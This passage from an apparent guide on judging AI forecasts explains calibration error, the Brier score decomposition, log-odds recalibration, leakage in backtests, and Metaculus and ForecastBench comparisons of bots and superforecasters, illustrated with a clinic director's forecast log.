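ECE = sum of (group's share of forecasts) × |observed rate − average forecast|

For the clinic's log, this is 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.07.

Expected calibration error (ECE) depends on where the confidence groups begin and end, especially when a model uses only a few values. Suppose a model gives 92% confidence to 50 answers, all of them right, and 98% to another 50, of which 45 are right. In a single group from 90% to 100%, the average confidence and the observed rate are both 95%, so ECE is zero. Splitting that group at 95% raises ECE to 0.08 for the same answers.

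Dai and Wang found that real results can shift almost as much. GPT-5.2's answers to general-knowledge questions had an ECE of 0.082 with ten groups of equal width, 0.102 with 20 such groups, and 0.051 with ten groups containing equal numbers of answers. About 41% of the answers had a confidence of exactly 95, so the last method would have to split those answers arbitrarily among at least five groups.

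A single common value can also account for nearly the whole error. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a confidence of 100 for 68% of its quiz answers, but only 79% of those were right. They contribute 0.68 × 0.21, or about 0.14, to its total ECE of 0.15. Knowing how often the model is right when it gives 100 is more useful than knowing its ECE. When a model uses so few distinct confidence values, the director can skip the grouping and list each value with its count and observed rate, as in the table above.

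### Sparse values and misleading comparisons

*Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, an Amazon study by Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé, reports that sparse confidence values distort other measures too. When the open model Qwen3-32B labelled 872 film reviews as positive or negative, it used only eight distinct confidence values and gave exactly 95% for more than half of its answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's values were similarly concentrated.

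People often use a model's confidence to decide which answers to accept and which to send to a human checker. When the 205 least confident labels from Qwen3-32B were set aside for checking, 97.9% of the rest were correct. At the next available cut-off, 345 labels were set aside and 98.7% of the rest were correct. Someone who needed 98% accuracy would have to check 140 more reviews by hand.

To compare methods of estimating confidence, researchers plot accuracy on the accepted answers against the share of answers passed on, and measure the area under the curve. A method that produces few distinct confidence values gives only a few points, so the area depends on how the researcher joins them. Across four classification tasks, agreement between repeated answers ranked first of five methods when the points were joined with straight lines, with an area of 0.808, but last when they were joined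 with steps, which hold accuracy constant until the next cut-off, with an area of 0.683. Token probabilities take many values and scored 0.723 either way.

Merdjanovska and colleagues recommend the steps. Straight lines are most misleading at the end of the curve. Accuracy is set to 100% by convention when the model declines every question, so the last line rises to 100% even if no cut-off can separate the remaining answers. Between cut-offs, however, steps slightly understate accuracy, because a user can discard some of the tied answers at random.

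To address the sparse values, the researchers averaged the digits that the model might have written, weighted by their token probabilities. This produced at least 630 distinct values on each task and raised the area under the steps from 0.713 to 0.736, but ECE hardly changed, from 0.235 to 0.234. Reaching 98% accuracy on the film reviews with this method meant leaving 28% of them unanswered. The published counts imply that choosing at random among the tied answers would have meant leaving about 26% unanswered on average, so some of the apparent benefit of finer values comes from breaking ties.

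### Splitting the Brier score

ECE ignores discrimination, while the Brier score mixes it with calibration. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy (not the Murphy whose forecasting system appeared earlier) showed how to separate them:

Brier score = calibration term − resolution + difficulty

To see why, take all the forecasts with the same stated probability p, and let o be the share of those events that happened. The average squared error for this group is (p − o)² + o(1 − o). The first term is the group's miscalibration. Averaged over all forecasts, the second term equals r(1 − r) minus the resolution, where r is the base rate and the resolution is the variance of the groups' observed rates around r.

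In the clinic's log, half of the events happened, so r is 0.5. The table weights each group by its share of the forecasts.

| Stated probability | Share | Calibration: share × (p − o)² | Resolution: share × (o − r)² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.2 | 0.002 | 0.018 |
| 40% | 0.3 | 0 | 0.003 |
| 70% | 0.3 | 0.003 | 0.003 |
| 90% | 0.2 | 0.002 | 0.018 |
| Total | 1 | 0.007 | 0.042 |

The difficulty is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so the Brier score is 0.007 − 0.042 + 0.25 = 0.215. The sum is exact here because every forecast in a group is the same. It is only approximate when groups are wide enough to include different forecasts.

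The difficulty term depends on the events, not the forecaster, so Brier scores from different sets of questions are not directly comparable. The term is also a crude measure, since a hundred coin tosses and a hundred easy yes-or-no questions, each split evenly between the two outcomes, would both have a difficulty of 0.25.

The calibration term is the most the director could gain on these forecasts by adjusting the stated numbers. Perfect recalibration would improve the score from 0.215 to 0.208. Any further improvement would require the assistant to get better at telling likely events from unlikely ones.

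### How much data it takes

Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster will look miscalibrated in a small sample. If events with a stated probability of 70% really do happen 70% of the time, the observed rate in n independent forecasts will usually (95% of the time) fall within this distance of 70%:

1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3 / n)

With 100 forecasts at 70%, that is about 9 percentage points either way. Pinning the rate down to 5 points takes about 320.

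The clinic's log has only 20 or 30 forecasts at each level. ECE uses the absolute size of each group's error, so chance errors in different groups add up instead of cancelling out. A perfectly calibrated assistant with the same mix of forecasts would average an ECE of about 0.06 by chance, so the observed 0.07 is weak evidence of miscalibration.

Checking forecasts of rare events takes even more data. If the assistant makes 300 forecasts of 1% and none of the events happens, the director can conclude only that the true rate is probably below 1%. Related outcomes also carry less information than independent ones. Suppose the assistant makes 100 forecasts of 70%, with ten depending on each of ten flu seasons, and outcomes within a season have a correlation of 0.2. The 100 forecasts then give about as much information as 36 independent ones, and the margin of error grows from 9 percentage points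 to 15.

### Recalibration in log-odds

A correction that requires only two estimates can make better use of a small log, because every forecast helps to determine both. The standard version works in log-odds:

logit(q) = a + b logit(p)

Here p is the stated probability, q is the corrected one, and logit is the natural logarithm of the odds. Logistic regression, which any statistics program can run, finds the a and b that give the best logarithmic score on past outcomes. If a is 0 and b is 1, the forecasts stay the same. A b between 0 and 1 pulls forecasts towards 50%, and a b above 1 moves them towards 0% or 100%. A negative a lowers every forecast, which helps if the assistant's probabilities are too high on average.

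Fitting the regression to the clinic's log gives an a of −0.10 and a b of 0.63, with a standard error of 0.17 for b. If the estimates needed no correction, b would be 1, which is slightly more than two standard errors away. The assistant is therefore probably overconfident. No single row of the table is convincing evidence of this, but the gaps in three rows are all in the same direction, and the regression combines them.

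The table shows the effect of rounding these estimates to a = 0 and b = 0.6.

| Stated | 50% | 70% | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected | 50% | 62% | 79% | 85% | 94% |

When a is 0, the correction raises the odds to the power b. For example, suppose b is 0.6 and the model's estimate is 95%, which is odds of 19 to 1. Since 19 to the power 0.6 is about 5.9, the corrected odds are 5.9 to 1, or 85%.

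A stated 100% has infinite log-odds, so the formula can't correct it. The analyst must first replace it with a lower value, and the result depends on which one. With b at 0.6, a replacement of 99% becomes 94%, while 99.9% becomes 98%. If a model often gives 100%, using the observed rate for that value directly is safer.

### When to push estimates outward

Most corrections in this literature make forecasts less extreme, because models tend to be overconfident. But an average of several forecasts may not be extreme enough, even if each forecast is well calibrated. Suppose five advisers all start from 50%, and each sees a separate piece of evidence that raises the probability to 70%. Their average is 70%, but someone who saw all five pieces of evidence would multiply the odds by 7/3 five times and get about 99%, which corresponds to b = 5.

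The right amount of adjustment depends on how much of the advisers' information is separate. If all five had read the same report, 70% would already be the right answer and b should be 1. The Good Judgment Project's researchers pushed their volunteers' averaged forecasts away from 50% because the volunteers had some separate information. Five runs of one assistant on the same facts are more like five people with the same report, so the director should leave the average of the runs alone unless past outcomes give a b clearly above 1.

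### Isotonic regression and the Beta-Bernoulli calibrator

Isotonic regression requires only that a higher stated probability never gets a lower corrected one, without assuming a formula for the correction. It starts from the observed rates and averages neighbouring rates that are out of order. For example, if events given 60%, 70% and 80% happened 55%, 70% and 62% of the time, with equal numbers of each, the 70% and 80% forecasts are both corrected to 66%. This method can fit patterns that the log-odds formula misses, but with few forecasts it will also fit chance variation.

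*Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty*, published in May 2026, introduces a more elaborate method called the Beta-Bernoulli calibrator. A small language model with about a billion parameters reads the question and another model's forecast. It describes the event's probability with a mixture of beta distributions, the curves described earlier for probability words. The mean of the mixture is the corrected forecast. The researchers trained the small model on 7,824 resolved questions from Polymarket and the forecasting platform Metaculus, using both the outcomes and the spread of human forecasts.

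The table gives results for forecasts by Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, on 1,614 later questions. Guessing would score 0.5 on the discrimination measure.

| Method | Brier score | Discrimination | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| As stated | 0.146 | 0.723 | 0.104 |
| Platt scaling | 0.129 | 0.723 | 0.034 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.129 | 0.724 | 0.038 |
| Beta-Bernoulli calibrator | 0.125 | 0.742 | 0.027 |

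Platt scaling is another name for a logistic correction with two parameters, a and b, but the version tested here uses p instead of logit(p). No choice of a and b in that version leaves all forecasts unchanged, so this is not quite a test of the log-odds formula.

All three corrections greatly improved calibration, but the corrected forecasts had Brier scores little or no better than a constant forecast's. About 83% of the test events did not happen, so forecasting 17% every time would have scored 0.141. Claude's stated forecasts scored slightly worse than this baseline, and the best correction beat it by only 0.016. For Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, isotonic regression improved the Brier score from 0.185 to 0.141, the same as the baseline.

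The Beta-Bernoulli calibrator was the only correction that clearly improved discrimination. It can do so because it also takes the question as input, so two events with the same initial forecast can get different corrected ones. In effect, it adds a second forecast, which had a discrimination of 0.650 without the initial one. Training the calibrator also requires thousands of resolved questions, and the clinic has a hundred.

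### Where a correction stops working

A monotone correction, one that never reverses the order of two forecasts, can't improve discrimination. The log-odds formula with a positive b and isotonic regression are both monotone. If the assistant gives a doomed project a higher chance of success than a promising one, neither method will put the promising project first.

A correction that works well on one set of questions may not work on another. The study that introduced the Beta-Bernoulli calibrator fitted corrections on Metaculus and Polymarket, then applied them to 3,208 questions from Kalshi, another betting exchange. For forecasts by Qwen3-32B, isotonic regression reduced ECE from 0.111 to 0.040 on the original test questions but raised it from 0.097 to 0.141 on Kalshi. Platt scaling also made calibration worse on Kalshi, while the Beta-Bernoulli calibrator reduced ECE to 0.059.

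One likely cause is a difference in base rates. A correction fitted where most events don't happen will tend to lower the forecasts, which makes them worse where events happen more often. Changes in difficulty can have a similar effect. The judge models described earlier were badly overconfident on hard comparisons but close to calibrated on easy ones, so a correction fitted to the hard set would have made their confidence on the easy set too low.

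A new prompt or model version can also change the pattern of errors, as Dixon's experiments with reworded prompts showed. The director should record the prompt and model version with every forecast, test a correction on forecasts she didn't use to fit it, and test it again after any change. If the new log is small, she can start with the old a and b but should treat them as provisional.

### Changing the question instead

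A forecaster can change how the model produces a number instead of correcting the number afterwards. *LEAP* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) has the model judge each piece of evidence separately, then combines the judgments with a fixed formula. The name stands for Likelihood Elicitation and Aggregation for Probabilistic forecasting, where a likelihood is the probability of seeing the evidence if a particular outcome is true.

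For the clinic's vaccination target, the method would start from a prior, the probability before looking at the evidence, of say 40%. The model would then read one item, such as a report that the clinic has hired a second nurse, without seeing the others, and label how strongly it supports or opposes the outcome. A table converts the label into likelihoods. For strong support, these are 0.85 if the clinic meets the target and 0.15 if it does not. Multiplying the prior odds by the ratio of the two, about 5.7, raises the odds from 0.67 to 3.8 and the probability from 40% to 79%.

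Counting the same evidence twice would cause overconfidence. If two web pages repeat the news about the nurse, treating them as separate items would raise the probability to 96%. LEAP therefore groups items that share a source and keeps one from each group. It also samples each label several times and weakens the likelihood if the answers differ.

Chen and colleagues compared this with a single prompt that contained all the same evidence. They tested five models on 157 forecasting questions and 190 research questions with known answers, rewritten to allow probabilities. LEAP's most probable answer was right more often for all five models. Its Brier score was better for three of them, most of all for Grok-4.20-Fast (0.192, down from 0.297), and about the same or slightly worse for the other two. These scores average over all the answer options, so they are not comparable with the yes-or-no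 scores above.

The researchers examined calibration on a sample of 60 tasks, using only GPT-5.4-mini.

| Method | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Single prompt | 0.269 | 0.184 |
| Single prompt with the same prior, average of two runs | 0.250 | 0.147 |
| LEAP without a prior | 0.281 | 0.213 |
| LEAP without grouping by source | 0.230 | 0.158 |
| Full LEAP | 0.206 | 0.088 |

The method in the second row used about as much text as full LEAP, so extra computation and access to the prior don't explain the whole gain. But the prior is essential, since LEAP without one did worse than the single prompt. The ECE figures are rough. With 60 tasks spread evenly over five groups, a perfectly calibrated forecaster would average an ECE of about 0.1 by chance. LEAP's 0.088 is therefore no evidence of miscalibration, but the sample was too small to rule out a moderate amount.

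A useful further test would compare LEAP with a single-prompt forecast that had been through a log-odds correction. Much of the single prompt's error came from overconfidence, which a correction fitted to past outcomes might reduce without LEAP's extra model calls. The correction could not change which answer ranked first, however, whereas LEAP raised the share of right answers from 65% to 69% for GPT-5.4-mini on the full set of tasks. LEAP also needs no record of past outcomes, so the director could use it before her log is long enough to fit a correction. But she would be relying on likelihoods such as 0.85 and 0.15, which the researchers fixed in advance and nobody has checked against events at a clinic.

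## Testing against historical outcomes

A backtest is a test of forecasts on questions whose outcomes are already known. It looks like a shortcut for a small clinic, which would need years to collect a hundred forecasts with outcomes. The director could describe the clinic as it stood in January 2024, ask the assistant for the chance that a project of that year would succeed, and look up the result the same afternoon. Researchers like backtests because they can score thousands of forecasts in a day and try two prompts on the same questions.

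A model asked to forecast as if it were January 2024 may still use information from after that date. This is called leakage, and it makes forecasts look better than they would have been at the time. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes many ways it can happen.

### Outcomes the model learned in training

Developers usually publish a training cutoff, the date at which a model's training data end. These dates are approximate, though testers often treat any later event as safe to test on. OpenAI gives October 2023 as the cutoff of GPT-4o. Asked when President Biden met Xi Jinping in 2023, the model replied that it knew of no such meeting. When Paleka and colleagues told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date, 15 November. That answer may have been a guess, since October newspapers had discussed a November visit.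 Either way, the first reply was a poor guide to what the model could produce. A model's release date is a safer limit than its cutoff, because developers rarely change a model's weights after release.

A model doesn't have to remember an outcome exactly to benefit from it. Suppose its honest forecast for a vaccination target would have been 40%, and the clinic met the target. The squared error is 0.36. If a faint memory of a news item moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 70%, the error falls to 0.09, so half the memory brings three quarters of the benefit. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, give the general rule. If leakage moves a forecast a share w of the way towards the outcome, it removes this share of the squared error:

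w(2 − w)

Leakage can reduce error very little when the forecast would have been good without it. A forecast of 95% for something that happened has a squared error of 0.0025. Leakage reduces error most on outcomes that surprised people at the time, which are also the questions on which a skilled forecaster would stand out.

Testers commonly check for leakage by comparing a model's scores before and after its cutoff. Zhang and Stadie show that this check can't work by itself. A model's training data is more informative about the months around its cutoff than about later ones, so its forecasts should get worse with time even if it has memorized no outcomes. They scored five leading models only on questions that resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff. Four of the five still did significantly better on the older half of the questions, by up to 0.061 on a Brier scale. Similar scores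 before and after the cutoff don't rule out leakage either, because nobody can observe how the model would have scored without memorized outcomes.

Measuring leakage therefore requires an outside reference. One method looks for a sudden drop in accuracy at the training cutoff, since legitimate knowledge should fade gradually while memorized outcomes stop there. To test this, Zhang and Stadie trained two copies of an open Qwen model on the same text, except that only one copy's documents stated the outcomes of forecasting questions. One such document per question improved the apparent Brier score by about 0.01, and 16 improved it by about 0.04. Modest leakage could therefore explain an advantage as large as the Claude models had over a constant forecast in Li and colleagues' test.

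The jump test detected the planted leakage, but the jump was 0.052, about twice the average inflation on the affected questions. The test found no significant jump at the cutoffs of four leading models, though it could have missed effects smaller than 0.05 to 0.11. For one of the four, GPT-5.5, a second comparison using forecasts that older OpenAI models had made in real time showed a jump of 0.078 at the December 2025 cutoff. This is some evidence of leakage, but one side of the cutoff had only 60 questions.

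### Search results that give the outcome away

Forecasting systems usually search the web, so a backtest has to hide everything published after the forecast date. Search engines' date filters do this badly. Paleka and colleagues searched for Nihon Hidankyo, the Japanese organization that won the Nobel Peace Prize in October 2024, and restricted the results to January through September of that year. One result was dated 14 January 2024 but mentioned the prize. Website owners update old pages without changing their dates, and sidebars and comments carry recent news.

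Even pages with correct dates can reveal later information, because today's search engine chooses and ranks them. A search for "wuhan" limited to the period before December 2018 prominently returned the city's Institute of Virology, which became famous only during the pandemic. Those results would give a forecaster a hint that was not available in 2018.

Discarding pages that mention later events only partly solves the problem. Before it was updated, a page might have contained evidence for the wrong answer, and discarding the page makes the question easier than it originally was. A better solution is to search an archive of pages saved at the time, using a simple method that doesn't rely on information about later events.

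### Questions that exist because something happened

One backtest dataset, generated from news articles, includes a question about whether someone will find a body in a trash can on a particular block of a named Detroit street in early November 2024. Nobody would have thought to ask this before it happened. Paleka and colleagues subjectively estimate that over 90% of the dataset has the same problem. Even weak classifiers could answer more than 80% of its yes-or-no questions correctly.

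Selecting questions for a backtest can also reveal their answers, even if the questions were fair when written. In 2021, "Will Queen Elizabeth live to be 100?" was a fair question. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so if a 2025 backtest includes the question with a known answer, that answer must be no. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one benchmark and 10% in another were easy to answer for this kind of reason. The director would make a similar mistake if she took past projects from the clinic's annual reports and those reports omitted abandoned projects.

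### Shared causes and superseded models

Many outcomes can depend on one event. Suppose a test asks 100 questions about US policy in 2025, and all the answers depend on a presidential election that each party seemed equally likely to win when the forecasts were due. An honest forecaster says 50% each time and scores 0.25. A gambler who bets on one party, and gives 90% to everything that would follow from its victory, scores 0.01 if it wins and 0.81 if it loses. Her expected score is 0.41, which is worse than the honest forecaster's 0.25. But if ten gamblers split evenly between the parties, five of them will beat every honest forecaster. The top scorer on such a test is therefore probably overconfident and lucky. Repeating the test from several starting dates, with different big events in each period, makes such luck less likely to last.

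A track record can also describe a model that people no longer use. On Metaculus, the ten best bots trailed professional forecasters by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025 and by about one point in early 2026, so someone relying on the 2025 result would have badly underestimated the newer systems. Testing newer models on the old questions doesn't solve this, because they may have seen the answers in training. Zhang and Stadie list cutoffs of August 2025 for GPT-5.4 and December 2025 for GPT-5.5, so a question that resolved in October 2025 is a fair test of GPT-5.4 but not GPT-5.5.

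### What a model misremembers

A model's memory of past events can still be useful as a warning. In *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts*, Bhaskara, Gupta and Yeon (2026) asked four recent models to recall the outcomes of 1,300 betting markets from 2023 and 2024. They graded each answer as wrong, right with factual errors in the explanation, or fully right, with a separate category for when a model said it didn't remember. For each forecast, they then found the ten past markets with the most similar wording and tested whether recall of those ten predicted the forecast's error.

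Wrong recall was the strongest sign of a poor forecast. Compared with partly correct recall, squared error rose by about 0.020 for each additional market among the ten that a model misremembered, and by about 0.007 for each one it didn't remember at all. A model that gives a false history of similar events may therefore forecast worse than one that reports remembering none.

The study doesn't show that false memories cause bad forecasts, since thin training data on a topic could cause both. The resolved markets closed before the models' training ended, so poor scores on them may reflect poor memory rather than poor forecasting. The open markets had no outcomes yet, so Bhaskara and colleagues measured error by the distance from the market price instead. Still, before asking about the flu campaign, the director can easily ask the assistant how similar campaigns turned out and check a few of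 its answers.

### Live tests

In a live test, forecasters answer before anyone knows the outcome, so neither training data nor search results can reveal it. However, results may take months, and testers can't rerun a changed prompt on the same questions under the same conditions, because new information has come out since. Outcomes with shared causes are still a problem, and a model can still look up and copy other people's forecasts.

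Metaculus designed its spring 2026 tournament to prevent copying. In it, 173 bots competed on 297 scored questions. Ten professional forecasters answered 99 of the same questions, and the bots did not see their forecasts. The organizers formed a team of the ten bots that scored best on the other questions, so a bot couldn't join through luck on the shared ones. They then compared the two teams' median forecasts, or their average forecasts for questions about quantities. The table also includes results from other seasons, and the summer figure comes from Wilson (2026), *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. A score of zero means the teams performed equally, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

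| Season | Bot team's score | Statistically clear win for the professionals? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The last two results don't establish that the bots equaled the professionals. The 95% confidence interval for spring ran from −4.87 to 2.37, so the bots could have been well behind or somewhat ahead. Both results also describe teams of specialized systems. In the summer, professionals took the four highest individual places.

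The spring tournament also shows how slow live testing is. It opened in January, and the analysis, Wilson's *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (2026), appeared on 2 September. By then, OpenAI had replaced GPT-5.1, the model used by the best of Metaculus's own bots. A sensible compromise is to use backtests to discard bad prompts and live tests to decide how far to trust the one that remains.

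### ForecastBench and the parity claim

ForecastBench is a live benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute. Half of its questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. A program generates the other half from databases, with questions such as whether a stock price will rise. Epoch AI, a research organization that republishes the results, notes that models cannot have seen the answers to unresolved questions in training.

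In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The top system, from the British startup Cassi AI, had a p-value of 0.41. If the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a difference at least this large in the tested direction 41% of the time. Two entries from xAI had p-values of 0.16 and 0.15, and one from Google DeepMind had a p-value of 0.14.

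A high p-value means only that the test did not detect a difference, which can easily happen with few questions. The institute cautions that the confidence intervals overlap substantially, that rankings may shift as more questions resolve, and that superforecasters last took part in 2024. It compares their results with those of newer systems using a statistical extrapolation that becomes less reliable over time.

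Good Judgment, a company that sells human forecasts, focused its reply, *Not So Fast*, on the age of that human record. It objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone in July 2024 and barely updated their answers, whereas they normally discuss and revise them. The company has a commercial interest in the dispute, but its point about method is sound. In *The Copier Line*, a forum analysis from August, Dominus (2026) counts 39 superforecasters who answered on a single day, and only 57 of their market questions have resolved.

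The benchmark partly adjusts for the different dates by subtracting the market's squared error on each market question. On those 57 questions, the superforecasters' Brier score was 0.0830 and the market's was 0.1003, so their adjusted score is −0.0173. Comparing this with a 2026 system's adjusted score assumes that markets are as hard to beat now as they were then. The comparison is unfair to newer systems if markets have become harder to beat. It also understates how well superforecasters would do today if using AI for research has improved their forecasts. The institute planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026 but doesn't appear to have published results by early December.

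### Beating the price on the screen

ForecastBench shows entrants a recent market price with each market question. An entrant could copy that price, so Dominus checked how many did better than it. Of 527 entries with enough resolved questions, 442 did significantly worse than the price. None did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests.

The correction matters because luck alone will make some entries look good. About 90 entries were not clearly worse than the price. If none of them had any real advantage, about two would still pass an ordinary significance test. Cassi's system and the superforecasters were the only two that did. Dominus argues that these two don't need the correction because other people had already singled them out. But the institute named Cassi's system because it led the same leaderboard, so its selection wasn't independent of the data.

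The comparison is also harsher on entrants than its summary suggests, because the adjusted score that Dominus tested uses the market price on the day forecasts were due, while entrants saw a price from ten days earlier. The later price had a Brier score of 0.0767, and the earlier one had 0.0843. Entries would score about 0.008 better on average against the price they saw, so fewer than 442 might be clearly worse than the market, and the best two would look stronger.

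Seeing the price raised the scores of the benchmark's own basic models, which lack the tools of outside entrants, from 51.5 to 68.1 on its published index. The index runs from 0 to 100, and constant forecasts of 50% score 50. Copying the price the models saw would have scored 70.9, so they made a good forecast slightly worse, and the 68.1 is not evidence of considerable skill.

Good Judgment raises the same concern about copying, citing GPT-4.5, an earlier model whose forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was given. It also summarizes a *Financial Times* backtest on US interest-rate decisions in which an AI system matched the market but didn't beat it, and cited market-based trackers in its written explanations. Copying a good price is a reasonable way to forecast, but it doesn't help with questions that have no market price.

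A track record has to beat the simplest forecast available from the same information. That forecast is the price for a market question, the base rate for a recurring event, and perhaps last year's result for something that seldom changes. In the clinic's log of 100 forecasts, the assistant's Brier score was 0.215, an error 14% lower than the 0.25 from always forecasting 50%.

Each kind of question should be compared separately, since an average can hide which kinds a forecaster predicts well. Paleka and colleagues imagine a test with 50 even-chance questions and 50 about events with a 5% chance. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but knows nothing about the other questions gets an average Brier score of 0.125, where lower is better. Another who knows nothing about the rare events but lowers her error on the even-chance questions from 0.25 to 0.15 averages about 0.10. Someone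 who cares mainly about rare disasters would still want the first forecaster, despite her worse average.

### The Metaculus Cup

An AI system won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting contest open to humans and bots, for the first time on 5 September 2026. The Hindustan Times reported that other AI systems came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. The winning bot's developer estimated that he had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. Metaculus's forecasters had earlier given a bot a 15% chance of winning this Cup, according to *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Scott Alexander's July blog post on Astral Codex Ten.

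A Cup has only about fifty questions, so luck plays a large part. The startup Preseen came third in the spring and missed the top five in the summer. The human entrants also may not be the world's best. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with Preseen, describes such successes as closer to exhibition results than to strict head-to-head tests. Metaculus's team comparison is better evidence of relative skill, and it also suggests that the gap is small.

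The Cup's scoring also differs from the director's situation. Points go to the entrants who stay closest to the right answer for longest, which favors a bot that reads the news all day and constantly revises its forecasts. But the director has to commit the money on one day, using the forecast she has then.

### Conditional, long-range and private questions

The director wants to know whether funding the project would reduce waits compared with not funding it, which is a conditional question. In a November post on the research agenda for AI forecasting, Astral Codex Ten reports that about a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute tested models on conditional questions and found that they did significantly worse on them. Experts at the institute expect gradual improvement and are preparing a benchmark. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 461*, Cassi replied that it is confident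 in its conditional forecasts and already sells them, but its confidence doesn't show how accurate they are.

Even a correct conditional forecast may not measure what the project would achieve. Suppose the clinic funds such projects only in years when it has extra staff. Waits will tend to fall in those years anyway, so the chance of success given funding will be high even if the project does nothing. Researchers can't rerun a real year without the funding, so the institute is using Freeciv, a strategy game in which they can load a saved game, change one decision and see what difference it makes.

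Long-range forecasts are hard to test because the Cup covers four months and capable AI forecasters haven't existed long enough to have a record over several years. Alexander asked two systems for the probability that US respiratory infections would halve by 2040, and they gave 7% and 8.8%. A human superforecaster gave 5 to 10%. Their agreement is mildly reassuring, but forecasters who use the same methods and evidence can make the same mistakes.

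Models forecasting private questions lack much of the information that helps in public tournaments. For example, there are no market prices or news reports on the clinic's waiting times. ForecastBench's basic models scored 51.5 without market prices, which is a reason for caution, although those models also lacked search tools and the clinic can supply its own records. The clinic can learn how well those records substitute for prices and news only by checking forecasts against its own outcomes.

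### Keeping a private record

The clinic does have one advantage in a backtest. If it never published its past results, they are unlikely to be in any model's training data. The director can give the assistant the documents that existed when each past project began and ask for the chance of success. She should include every project of that kind, abandoned ones too, and check that nobody edited the documents later. If the same pandemic disrupted five of the projects, she shouldn't treat them as five independent tests. This will help her choose a prompt, but she still needs a live record:

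1. **Fix the question and the resolution rule before asking.** Name the event, the deadline, the data source and the person who decides. Write down what would make the question void, such as the clinic not funding the project.
2. **Find a base rate.** Choose the group of similar past cases before seeing the assistant's answer, so that the answer can't influence the choice. If 4 of 10 comparable projects met their targets, the baseline is 40%.
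3. **Log the forecast on the day.** Record the probability, the date, the full prompt, the model version, the documents supplied and whether the assistant could search the web.
4. **Leave old entries alone.** A revised forecast gets a new line with its own date, and void questions stay in the log.
5. **Score the assistant and the baseline on the same questions.** The difference between their squared errors shows what the assistant added.

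The entry for the waiting-time project might look like this.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | If we fund the project, will the average wait in June 2027 be below 20 minutes? |
| Resolution | Average over all visits in the booking system; the practice manager decides on 10 July |
| Void if | The clinic doesn't fund the project, or the booking system loses more than five days of data |
| Baseline | 40% (4 of 10 similar projects) |
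| Forecast | 70%, average of five runs, 12 January 2027 |
| Conditions | Model version, prompt 3, no web search, staffing file of 4 January |

If waits fall below 20 minutes, the assistant's 70% estimate has a squared error of 0.09 and the baseline's 40% estimate has one of 0.36, so the assistant's error is lower by 0.27. If they don't, the errors are 0.49 and 0.16, and the assistant's is higher by 0.33. A single result can't show which is more accurate in general. If the true probability and the assistant's estimate were both 70% for every project, and the baseline's were always 40%, it would take about 37 independent outcomes to make the assistant's advantage reasonably clear. If the true probability and the assistant's estimate were both 50%, it would take about 400.

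Only funded projects will produce outcomes, and most will be projects with high forecasts. To test the assistant's low forecasts, the director can add questions that will resolve whichever projects she funds, such as whether a nurse will resign by summer.

Dates matter most when forecasters are being compared. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026), from a group of political scientists who monitor American democracy, is a good public example. It keeps annulled and resolved questions visible and dates each source's forecasts. One company's forecasts date from 16 June and the experts' cutoff was 27 July, so the experts had up to six more weeks of news. Without the dates, a reader might mistake that advantage for skill.

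When the model changes, the director should start a new record and keep it separate from the old one. If she has a hundred outcomes for the old model and five for the new one, only those five test the model she is using. If the old version is still available, she can ask both versions every open question for a few months and score their answers against the same outcomes.

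## What would make a value estimate right

The director can use her log to score the assistant's percentages, but not the worth figures in its original reply, which were 9 for more vaccinations, 6 for shorter waiting times and 5 for safer computer systems. To score those, she would have to know what they are estimates of. A worth of 9 could mean at least three things, and each needs a different check.

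| What the figure estimates | Example | What could prove it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A measurable consequence | The campaign will prevent 120 days of illness | Sickness records, compared with earlier years or similar clinics |
| What a particular person prefers | The director would rather have the campaign than shorter waits | Her own choices, and her judgement after thinking it over |
| The preference the model itself shows | The model picks the campaign when it has to choose | Only the model's other answers |

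The 120 days are a forecast, so the director can log and score them like any other, although nobody can directly observe how much illness there would have been without the campaign. But even a perfect forecast wouldn't determine the ranking. If one project prevents 120 days of illness and another saves patients 3,000 hours in the waiting room, which matters more depends on what the director or her patients prefer. If her prompt doesn't say whose preferences count, the assistant's 9 may reflect only a leaning from its training.

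### Direct rating

The assistant's figures are direct ratings, numbers on a fixed scale such as 0 to 10 or 0 to 100. Ratings are quick to collect, but they can safely be used only to rank projects. A project rated 8 isn't necessarily worth twice as much as one rated 4, since one person might use 0 for a useless project and another for a harmful one. A scale from 0 to 100 has the same problem, so a 63 isn't a more precise measurement than a 6.

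The choice of scale can also change the result. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) gave five leading models of the time, including GPT-4o, pairs of job application letters. Each pair was one letter rewritten in two opposite cultural tones, such as individualist and collectivist. Switching between scales of four, five and six points significantly changed the ratings on five of the six cultural dimensions tested. Rating each letter alone instead of comparing the two changed the ratings on three dimensions, as did asking for reasons first.

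### The standard gamble

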